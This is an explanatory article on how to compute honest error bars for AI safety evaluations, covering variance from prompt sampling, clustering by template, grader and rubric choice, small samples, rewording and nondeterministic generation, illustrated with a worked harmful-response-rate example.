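# Sources of variance in AI safety evaluations and the claims that depend on them

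## What a safety score estimates and what its error bar leaves out

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model behaves harmfully. Commonly, an evaluator sends the model written requests, labels each response harmful or safe, and reports the share labeled harmful. Messing (2026) writes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that evaluations drive decisions about which models to deploy and which safety standards to adopt.

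The reported share is an estimate that would have been different with other requests, on another run, or under another person's idea of harm. Careful evaluators report it with an error bar, a range that shows how far the estimate might be from the quantity they wanted to know. The usual error bar accounts for only some of these differences, and whether the omissions matter depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude.

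### From test prompts to a conclusion about real use

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chat model gives harmful answers. Its evaluators collect 500 test prompts, such as requests for help forging a prescription or advice on following someone home. Another team with the same instructions would have collected 500 different prompts.

The evaluators send each prompt to the model and keep one response, called a generation. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on another.

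A grader then labels the responses. The grader may be a person, but evaluators increasingly use a second language model, often called an "LLM judge". Graders make mistakes and differ in strictness. They also work from a rubric, the written instructions on what counts as harmful, and whoever writes it has to settle questions with no obvious answer, such as whether a response is harmful if the model refuses but then reveals a useful detail, and whether it matters that the same detail is on the first page of a web search. Even the rubric's layout can matter. When *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of model graders, replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction, one grader's agreement with the reference labels fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, far more than it varied between reruns. The size of the effect, and on hard queries even its direction, depended on the combination of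 grader and model.

If the grader labels 100 responses harmful, the harmful-response rate is 20%. The last step is to draw a conclusion, which usually goes beyond what was tested, such as that the model helps about one time in five when people ask it for something dangerous. That conclusion is about the deployment population, meaning the prompts, users, tools and settings that the model encounters in real use. Real users may ask less directly than evaluators do, in another language, or forty messages into a conversation.

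The 20% depends on five things that could have been different: the prompts, the generations, the grader, the rubric, and the gap between the test and real use. Official guidance addresses most of these, but mostly for tests of capability. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union. It defines an evaluation protocol by which items are chosen, how prompts are formatted, how the model is queried and how responses are scored, and it recommends that test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical. Its scope excludes red-team testing, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results, so a harmful-response test like this one falls largely outside it.

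### What the 1.8 points cover

If the company repeated its study with fresh prompts and fresh generations, it might get 18.6% one time and 21.4% the next, instead of 20% again. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the original values. The standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the study is called the standard error.

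The standard error can be estimated from a single study. For a share p from n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.20 × 0.80/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 16.5% to 23.5%. Over many repetitions of the study, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the quantity being estimated, provided the standard error accounts for everything that could have varied.

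Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this calculation for language models. He asks evaluators to imagine that their questions are random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

variance of the estimate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful response, and the same prompt can draw different responses on different runs. With a single generation per prompt, the scatter among the 500 labels includes both kinds of variation, so the 1.8 points cover the choice of prompts and the randomness of generations.

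The error bars cover no other source of variance. All 500 labels came from one grader using one rubric, so no formula can estimate from them how much the score would vary with a different grader or rubric. Messing looked at 13 well-known benchmarks and found none that separately estimated the variance due to prompt wording, the model's randomness setting, or combinations of sources. In his own safety demonstration, the usual standard errors were 43% too small, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the target only 80% of the time.

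### The fixed test and the wider population of questions

Whether 1.8 points is the right figure for prompts and generations depends on the target quantity, or estimand, which is the exact quantity the score is supposed to estimate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), distinguishes two such quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

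A harmful-response rate has the same two targets. Suppose the company's model is perfectly consistent, so that 100 of the 500 prompts always draw a harmful response and the other 400 never do. The rate on those 500 prompts is then exactly 20%, because no rerun would change it. The rate over all similar prompts is still uncertain by 1.8 points, since another 500 might have included 90 or 110 such prompts. Now suppose instead that every prompt has the same one-in-five chance of a harmful response on each run. All the scatter then comes from the generations, and the 1.8 points apply to both targets. Real models fall somewhere between, so the usual formula suits the wider population and tends to overstate the uncertainty about the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the work, confirms both points for a simple average of question scores.

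Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, partly using regression models, which give more precise estimates but require further assumptions. NIST points out that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A difference is significant here if it is too large to attribute to the chance variation in the error estimate.

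Suppose two perfectly consistent models answer the same 500 safety prompts. Model A responds harmfully to 100 and model B to 115, with 60 prompts in common. B's rate of harmful responses on these prompts is certainly 3 percentage points higher, but it may not be higher on similar prompts in general. The evidence for that comes from the 95 prompts on which only one model responded harmfully. B did so on 55 and A on 40, a split that chance could easily produce. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 and includes zero. A press release calling B "less safe than A" would be correct about the 500 prompts tested, but the test wouldn't prove that claim for other prompts.

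### Fixed and random sources

NIST applies this distinction to questions, but evaluators face the same choice with every source of variance. A source is fixed if the claim concerns only the conditions in the study, such as the particular grader or rubric used, and random if those conditions represent others the evaluator could have used.

Whether a source of variance counts as random or fixed depends on what the investigator wants to know. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random because a benchmark's makers could have picked other items or phrased things differently. He treats the randomness setting and the choice of grading model as fixed because he considers them discrete choices with no meaningful population to sample from, and he recommends reporting how far the result moves when they change. Someone who wants to know what a typical competent grader would find has reason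 to treat graders as random instead. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module on the branch of educational measurement that supplies most of these ideas, leaves the decision to the investigator. For example, one investigator studying essay scores might count only college instructors with a doctorate in English as potential raters, and another might define the pool differently.

If the evaluator means the claim to hold across a source of variance, the error estimate must include that source. Otherwise, the evaluator must name the source as a condition of the claim. The company could write, for example, "On prompts like these, under this rubric and as labelled by this grader, the model's harmful-response rate is 20%, give or take 3.5 points." Without the words about rubric and grader, the 3.5 points would be too small, because the claim would also cover other rubrics and graders,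 and the error estimate doesn't include that variation.

Tal Yarkoni argued in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that a verbal claim and the statistical model behind it must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations. He observed that psychologists routinely model the variation between the people they test, but rarely model the variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites, even though they clearly intend to generalize over those too. This omission can dramatically increase false positives. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the point to language models, where researchers who draw one generation per prompt may attribute a chance difference to the prompt's wording.

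*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter on leaderboards for AI agents, where each model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The paper's reliability coefficient is the share of variance, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the entries being ranked rather than error. When the researchers ranked complete systems, each a model in its particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 across benchmarks. When they used the same data to rank the models themselves, so the ranking had to hold when the scaffold changed, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. If a model works especially well with one scaffold, that advantage counts as signal for a buyer who will use that scaffold, but as error for a reader who wants to know which model is better in general.

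Naming a condition is a legitimate way to satisfy the rule, and it takes one sentence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, does this by stating that the study did not vary prompt wording or scoring method. Its intervals cover the uncertainty from sampling its 225 short scenarios, on the assumption that these represent a broader domain. Readers therefore know what the intervals exclude, though not how large the excluded part is.

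### Bias within one study, variance across studies

Bias is an error in one direction that repeating the same procedure does not average out. NIST's *Appendix D1. Terminology* (1994) formally defines this kind of error, called systematic error, as the mean of infinitely many measurements under the same conditions, minus the value of the thing measured. Random error is the rest of a measurement's error.

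Suppose the company's rubric counts a refusal as harmful if it contains a useful detail, and that this rule adds 4 points to the rate compared with the average of the rubrics that other competent authors would have written. Every label in the study depends on the same rule, so the 4 points will remain even if the evaluators rerun the model, replace the prompts and collect thousands more responses. Within the study, the rubric therefore acts as a bias, and the scatter of the labels can't reveal it because they all share it.

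The same 4 points become part of the variance if we consider all the studies that different teams could have run. Another team's rubric might have taken 3 points off, and a third team's might have added 1. The rubric is then a source of variance like any other, and somebody could estimate its standard deviation by trying several rubrics. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* contrasts repeatability conditions, where all influences on the result stay constant and so add nothing to its variability, with reproducibility conditions, where some or all of them vary and do add to it. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* warns that a "random" component may become "systematic", or the reverse, when someone uses the corresponding quantity differently.

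More test prompts therefore cannot correct the omission. Suppose harmful-response rates under different competent rubrics have a standard deviation of 4 points (an invented figure), and the company wants its claim to hold across rubrics. With one rubric and 500 prompts, the full standard error is √(1.8² + 4²) = 4.4 points. Adding prompts reduces only the 1.8, so the standard error stays above 4 points however many prompts the company uses.

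| Test prompts | Usual standard error | Standard error with the choice of rubric included | Chance that the usual 95% interval contains the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 4.4 points | 58% |
| 5,000 | 0.57 points | 4.0 points | 22% |
| 50,000 | 0.18 points | 4.0 points | 7% |

The interval gets worse as the study grows, because it narrows around the result from one rubric. Messing found the same pattern in simulations where the interval omitted variance from prompt wording and graders. Hardy and colleagues calculated that, for agent leaderboards, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because there would still be few scaffolds.

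Graders can cause the same problem, and rerunning one grader will not reveal it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran a grader ten times on the same responses and compared three graders with one another. The spread between graders was two to four times the spread between runs. On faithfulness, one grader averaged 0.898 and another averaged 0.823, a gap that persisted across samples. An evaluator using only one of those graders would have seen steady scores and might have assumed they were accurate.

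Some differences between graders do shrink with more prompts, however. They come from interactions, meaning variance that a combination of sources produces beyond what each contributes alone. Messing had three model graders label 141 responses to safety prompts, and 44% of the total variance came from the interaction between response and grader. The graders disagreed much more about which responses were safe than about the overall rate. These disagreements partly cancel in an average over many responses, and doubling the number of responses was the most effective single improvement in Messing's projections. Adding responses does not reduce the error from a grader who is stricter across the board.

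Adding test prompts also does not reduce the variance from an interaction that doesn't involve the prompts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that the way researchers instructed their model graders accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores by itself, while the interaction between instruction and grader accounted for 5.6%. An evaluator who asks whether a certain style of instruction raises scores therefore has to specify the grader, even with a larger set of test prompts.

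An unrepresentative set of prompts, like the rubric, can cause errors that adding more of the same prompts won't fix. If the company's evaluators took all 500 from one public list of blunt requests in English, then 5,000 more from that list would give a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour only on blunt English requests. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes generalizing from the sampled items to more items of the same kind from generalizing to the property of interest, such as safety in deployment. Larger samples help only with the first. Messing concedes that even his more complete standard errors have this limitation, since a toxicity test without coded hate speech will give precise estimates that miss part of the domain.

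Imagining other studies can turn only some of this bias into measurable variance. If every team that might have built the test would also have written blunt English prompts, their results would agree closely and could all be wrong about real users in the same direction. Messing similarly points out that averaging over several graders reduces the variance but not any bias they share. Only evidence from outside the shared practice, such as prompts from actual users or labels from people with a different stake in the outcome, can reveal such an error.

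## Variation from the choice of test prompts

The company calculated its standard error of 1.8 points as if its evaluators had picked each of the 500 prompts independently. But evaluators often write a few dozen templates, such as "How can I get [drug] without a prescription?", and fill in the blanks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that real benchmarks draw their prompts from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. A model that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth prompt adds much less information than the first.

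### Clustered standard errors

For n independent prompts with scores sᵢ and average score s̄, the standard error of the average is

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When every score is 0 or 1, this formula gives almost the same result as √(p(1 − p)/n), which gave 1.8 points. The longer formula also works for fractional scores, such as a severity grade between 0 and 1 or the average of several responses to one prompt.

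The formula leaves out the covariance between scores on related prompts, which measures how far two scores tend to rise and fall together and usually isn't zero for two prompts from the same template. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself. Only the n self-pairs remain when the prompts are independent, because the covariance between different prompts' scores is then zero.

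Social scientists developed the standard remedy, and Miller brought it into language-model evaluation in the 2024 paper that later work on the subject takes as its starting point. He groups the prompts into clusters, assumes that the clusters are independent of one another, and keeps the covariances inside each cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The last sum runs over all pairs of different prompts in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two prompts from one template both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If scores within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

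Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one (1.34 points against 0.44). The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. He concluded that the error bars in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for reading comprehension.

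A shortcut gives the size of the effect before anyone runs a test. Suppose every cluster has m prompts and the scores of any two prompts in a cluster have correlation ρ. Each prompt then has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ times the prompt's own variance, so the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

which survey statisticians call the design effect. If the company's 500 prompts came from 50 templates of 10, with a within-template correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision, is 500/3.7, or about 135. The standard error at a 20% rate rises from 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval widens from 16.5–23.5% to 13.3–26.7%. The narrower interval would contain the target only about 69% of the time.

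More templates help much more than more prompts per template:

| Templates × prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample size | Standard error at a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 227 | 2.7 points |
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 135 | 3.4 points |
| 10 × 50 | 500 | 32 | 7.1 points |
| 50 × 100 | 5,000 | 163 | 3.1 points |

The 0.3 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Miller's ratio for MGSM implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of one question, if each question appears in ten languages. The effect of clustering varies widely across other tests. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models. The effective sample size was about 130, and the error bars were six times wider than the usual ones. By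 contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that clustering by prompt made almost no difference to data from Arena, where people judge pairs of model answers, because users there rarely reuse a prompt. None of these is a harmful-response test, so a safety evaluator should calculate the correlation from their own results.

### Choosing the cluster

A prompt can belong to several groups at once. For example, an evaluator might take a scenario about prescription fraud from a news article, use a template to write requests within that scenario, and translate the requests into six languages. The evaluator has to decide which of these groups to treat as the cluster.

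*GYROval* cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to cluster depends on how the investigators sampled, not only on whether results are correlated. In practice, the cluster is the unit that another team would have replaced if it had rebuilt the test from scratch. If that team would have written new templates, the template is the cluster. If it would have started from new news articles, everything derived from one article belongs in the same cluster, whatever the template or language. When groups are nested, clustering at the outermost level that the team would have replaced also accounts for correlations at the inner levels.

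*KinyaMed* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to resample individual rows when many come from the same sentence. Its evaluation set has 17,942 rows, all permutations of nine sentences. Resampling the rows estimates how the score would change with more permutations of those nine sentences, which the paper calls "a quantity nobody wants to know". The paper therefore resamples sentences and merges different phrasings of one concept into a single cluster, even though this leaves fewer independent units.

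Test prompts can share an origin that is easy to miss. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. He first split the templates at each difficulty level into two halves that were meant to be separate. But templates at different levels derived from the same 100 original questions, so most of the questions in one half also appeared in the other. He had to redo the split by original question. A safety team that writes a mild and a severe version of each scenario would face the same problem.

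Harm categories usually need different treatment. Suppose the company decided in advance to include 100 prompts each on fraud, weapons, drugs, stalking and self-harm. Rates will differ between categories, but another team following the same plan would use the same five, so the categories add no variation between studies. Qiu demonstrated this by grouping the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, by subject and difficulty. When each draw took problems from a random selection of these groups, the design effect formula predicted the extra scatter fairly well. When he fixed the mix of groups, the extra scatter disappeared and the usual intervals contained the target 99% of the time. The formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, so a good fit doesn't prove that the grouping is a source of error.

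Treating categories as clusters would also change the claim. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled whole subjects instead of single questions as a check on its results, and notes that this "changes the sampling population". An evaluator should treat categories as clusters only if the claim extends to categories of harm that the test left out.

### When there are few clusters

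The clustered formula underestimates the standard error, on average, when there are few clusters. With only one cluster it gives a standard error of zero, because the deviations from the average add up to zero. *GYROval* cites a common econometrics minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, tests that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

Qiu measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic in different arrangements. He compared the usual confidence interval with one from a cluster bootstrap. This method recalculates the score on many artificial samples, each made by drawing whole templates at random from those in the test.

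| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Usual 95% intervals containing the target | Cluster bootstrap intervals containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true scatter more than tripled. The bootstrap did much better but also fell short with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, bootstrap intervals contained the target 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one.

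With perhaps 10 to 50 clusters of similar size, a simple option is to average the scores within each cluster and treat those averages as the data. To allow for the small number of averages, the evaluator calculates the confidence interval by multiplying the standard error by a value from Student's t-distribution. With ten templates, and so ten averages, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96.

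With fewer clusters, the correlation within clusters has to be estimated from data outside the test. Qiu estimated the within-template correlation from 15 other questions and widened the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage, the share of intervals that contain the target, back to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of ten earlier systems served the same purpose, even when all the tasks came from one repository. A company that tests every new model on similar prompts would already have such results.

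The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Some safety tests similarly count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts draws a harmful response, so they would need a correction tested on that kind of score.

Qiu's predictions also depended on the size of the pool. If the company has a library of 60 templates and uses 50, another draw from the library would share most of them, so the between-template part of the variance is multiplied by 1 − 50/60, or one sixth. Leaving out such terms put Qiu's predictions off by 13% to 35%. The reduction is valid only for claims about the library, not for claims about templates that nobody has written yet.

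### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Evaluators often care less about a rate than about which of two models has the lower one. Giving both models the same prompts makes this comparison more precise, because some requests are more likely to draw harmful responses from any model. An unlucky selection of such requests raises both rates and largely drops out of the difference:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

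In the earlier example of models A and B, an analyst who had only the two failure rates would calculate a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. The smaller standard error of 1.9 points comes from scoring each of the 500 prompts +1, 0 or −1 according to which model failed. Getting the same precision from separate sets of prompts would take about 1.8 times as many prompts per model. Miller calls the reduction from pairing "free" and recommends that developers publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores, since outsiders can't calculate these from two overall rates.

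The paired variance also tells an evaluator how large a test to build. Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts needed to detect a true difference δ in 80% of studies, with a 5% false-alarm rate, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the paired difference on one prompt) / δ²

For the two models above and a difference of 3 points, this gives about 1,650 prompts. Miller's illustrative figures gave 969, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions.

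Templates can also add error to paired comparisons. *Who Gets Named* (2026), in which four models each answered 120 prompts five times, applied a design effect of 5.9 when comparing groups of prompts but none when comparing models. Every model had answered every prompt, so widening the error would have "correct[ed] in the wrong direction". This reasoning holds for requests that are equally risky for all the models. But if model B is worse than A only on certain templates, the differences are correlated within templates, and another set of templates could reverse the result. Miller's paired formula accounts for this by applying the clustered calculation to the differences. Even a correlation of 0.2 between differences within a template would raise the 1.9 points to 3.3.

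*DiagnosticIQ* shows that a ranking can depend on whether the analysis treats questions that share a rule as independent. Treating them as independent made the p-values for the closest comparisons between top models about a third of the correct size, so the evidence for a difference looked stronger than it was. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.) When the analysis used one average per rule, none of the four closest pairs differed significantly.

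### Small test sets

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that relying on the theorem is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred data points. Test sets this small are common in safety work too, if only because evaluators split larger ones into categories.

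They tested the intervals in simulation, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates, generated 200 artificial test results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer questions. The ordinary bootstrap also fell short of 95%.

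The failures are easiest to see near 0% and 100%, where safety scores tend to lie. Suppose a model responds harmfully to one of 30 prompts. The usual interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, but a rate can't be negative. If the model had responded harmfully to none, the interval would have had no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every rate that is statistically compatible with the result when the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of the observed one. Here it runs from 0.6% to 16.7%. Their Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, updates on the results, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. After S harmful responses to N prompts, that distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which here gives an interval from 0.8% to 16.7%.

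For clustered questions, they propose a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. These rates vary around an overall rate, and the model estimates the amount of variation from the data. In their simulations, only this model's intervals had the right coverage at every test size, while intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small tests. To compare two AI models on the same questions, they fit a statistical model that includes the correlation between the two sets of answers. This method also outperformed the standard paired interval on small tests.

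The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the main experiments generated data from the assumptions those methods make. The simulated clusters were also tight, with an average within-cluster correlation of about 0.6. In tests of other assumptions, Bowyer and colleagues found that when true rates were concentrated around 17% or 83%, the Bayesian intervals for small independent samples were too wide, which is safer than too narrow, and those for clustered data stayed close to their nominal coverage. Each calculation took at most a fifth of a second.

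Later tests support the advice for single rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and a similar Bayesian interval, Jeffreys, performed best on yes-or-no scores in synthetic and real evaluation data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%, though it fell to 89% at one extreme combination of 11 cases and a 95% true rate. The advice for clustered data has less independent support. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for such data, but Qiu's correction now provides one for evaluators who can use earlier results.

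Miller relies on the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it there, so they disagree less than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. For the company's 500 prompts, the choice of confidence interval hardly matters, but ignoring the templates nearly halves the error bar. For a single harm category with 50 prompts from five templates, both problems are serious.

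### Rewording the same request

An evaluator can word the same request in many ways. One who wrote "How do I forge a prescription?" could have written "What's the best way to fake a prescription?" or made a typing error. Evaluators can treat wording as a further level of sampling, where each version is one draw from the possible ways of making a request, just as the request is one draw from the possible requests.

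In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording affects scores on ordinary capability tests. They altered the questions in eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, stray punctuation or irrelevant context, or by paraphrasing. Human and model checkers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they examined kept all the crucial information. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures compare the original with the worst version of each type, so a typical rewording lowers scores less. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

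Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this share also includes any randomness in the models' responses and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

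If the evaluators running a safety test word each of 500 unrelated requests independently, the usual standard error already covers the variation from wording. Suppose they now write four versions of each request, and half the variance lies between versions of the same request. The 2,000 responses then form 500 clusters of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster, so the effective sample size is 800. The standard error is 1.4 points, down from 1.8 with one version of each request. An analyst who treated all 2,000 responses as independent would wrongly report 0.9.

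Wording that all the prompts share is a bigger problem, because any effect it has on the overall rate doesn't average out. For example, every request might begin with the same sentence or come from one author with a distinctive style. Estimating the effect requires running the whole set under several different shared wordings. The drops in *Brittlebench* are of this kind, because each change applied to every question.

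Averaging over wordings is also appropriate only when the claim is about typical phrasing. If the claim is about users who keep rewording a request until the model complies, the relevant figure is the compliance rate for the worst of many wordings, rather than the average.

### The objection that nobody drew the prompts at random

A standard error for the choice of prompts estimates how much a score would vary if evaluators drew other random sets of prompts from the same population. In practice, evaluators write prompts, copy them from earlier benchmarks and discard the ones they find uninteresting, so the original set is not a random sample. Miller's "super-population" of questions is imaginary, and a critic can reasonably ask whether a standard error that assumes random draws from it measures anything.

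The company could limit its claim to the 500 prompts in the fixed set, as Keller and colleagues do with benchmark accuracy. It then couldn't claim anything about other prompts, and few people care about those 500 for their own sake.

Evaluators can also sample from a real population of prompts instead of an imagined one. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that evaluators choose which tasks to run, so they can take a true probability sample, in which every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The company could write 600 templates, or collect several thousand requests, and use a random number generator to choose among them. The standard error would then describe the uncertainty about that pool. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the pool resembles prompts outside it.

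Most existing test sets allow neither reply. For them, the best defence of the standard error is that it estimates how much the score would change if similar people built another test in the same way, provided that the choices of template or scenario were roughly as independent as random draws. A critic can doubt that assumption, but anyone who says model B is less safe than model A in general is already claiming that the result would hold for other prompts. Omitting the error bar leaves that claim in place without showing how uncertain it is. The objection therefore weakens the general claim more than it weakens the error bar, which is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

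The critic is still right about selection, which can shift the score without widening its error bar. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* simulated a non-random sample by giving responses that a participant had rejected about twice the chance of being chosen that other responses had. Treating that sample as random produced a bias as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey, and it could not be detected from the labels alone. Safety evaluators often select in a similar way when they drop prompts that models always refuse. If they are twice as likely to keep a prompt that draws a harmful response as any other prompt, a rate of 11% in the original pool becomes 20% in the finished test. The company can prevent this by choosing its prompts at random from the pool before it runs any of them on a model.

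## Variation between repeated responses and between training runs

Even if the company chose its 500 prompts at random and used the same ones in every evaluation, the model's harmful-response rate would still vary because its responses would differ each time.

### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as they are, lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. The random picks come from a number generator, which repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

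Repeated responses to the same prompt often differ, even when the seed is fixed or the temperature is set to 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an evaluator can't control.

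The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely to be ranked first. From that token on, the model is continuing a different text. Setting a seed can't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes the same distinction. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size fixes the problem, but only the server's operator can install it.

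### How much extra generations help

Let x be the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful response. The variance between prompts is then the variance of x, and the variance within a prompt is x(1 − x) for a single label (1 for harmful, 0 for safe). If the evaluators draw K generations per prompt and average the labels, only the within-prompt part shrinks:

variance of the estimate = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

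Miller works through the case where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. One generation per prompt gives a total of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. With K generations the total is 1/12 + 1/(6K), or (1 + 2/K)/12. Dividing by 1/4 gives the variance relative to a single generation:

(1 + 2/K) / 3

| Generations per prompt | Variance, relative to one generation | Standard error, relative to one generation |
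|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

The second generation achieves half of the reduction that is possible at all.

The probabilities in a safety test probably aren't evenly spread, since models almost always refuse some requests. The company can measure how its own variance divides within and between prompts by running every prompt twice. Suppose 40 of the 500 prompts, or 8%, get a different label the second time. If a prompt has probability x of getting a given label, its two labels differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the variance within that prompt. The average variance within a prompt is therefore half of 8%, or 0.04. At an overall rate of 20%, the total variance of a label is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so a quarter of it lies within prompts.

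Ten generations per prompt would then lower the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.6 points. The same 5,000 responses from 5,000 independent prompts would bring it down to 0.57, so new prompts are the better purchase if the claim covers similar prompts in general. For a claim about the fixed set of 500, the extra generations are worth much more, and cut the standard error from 0.9 to 0.3 points. (An interval based only on reruns fits only this narrower claim.)

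The ten generations from one prompt form a cluster, so an analyst shouldn't treat the 5,000 labels as independent.

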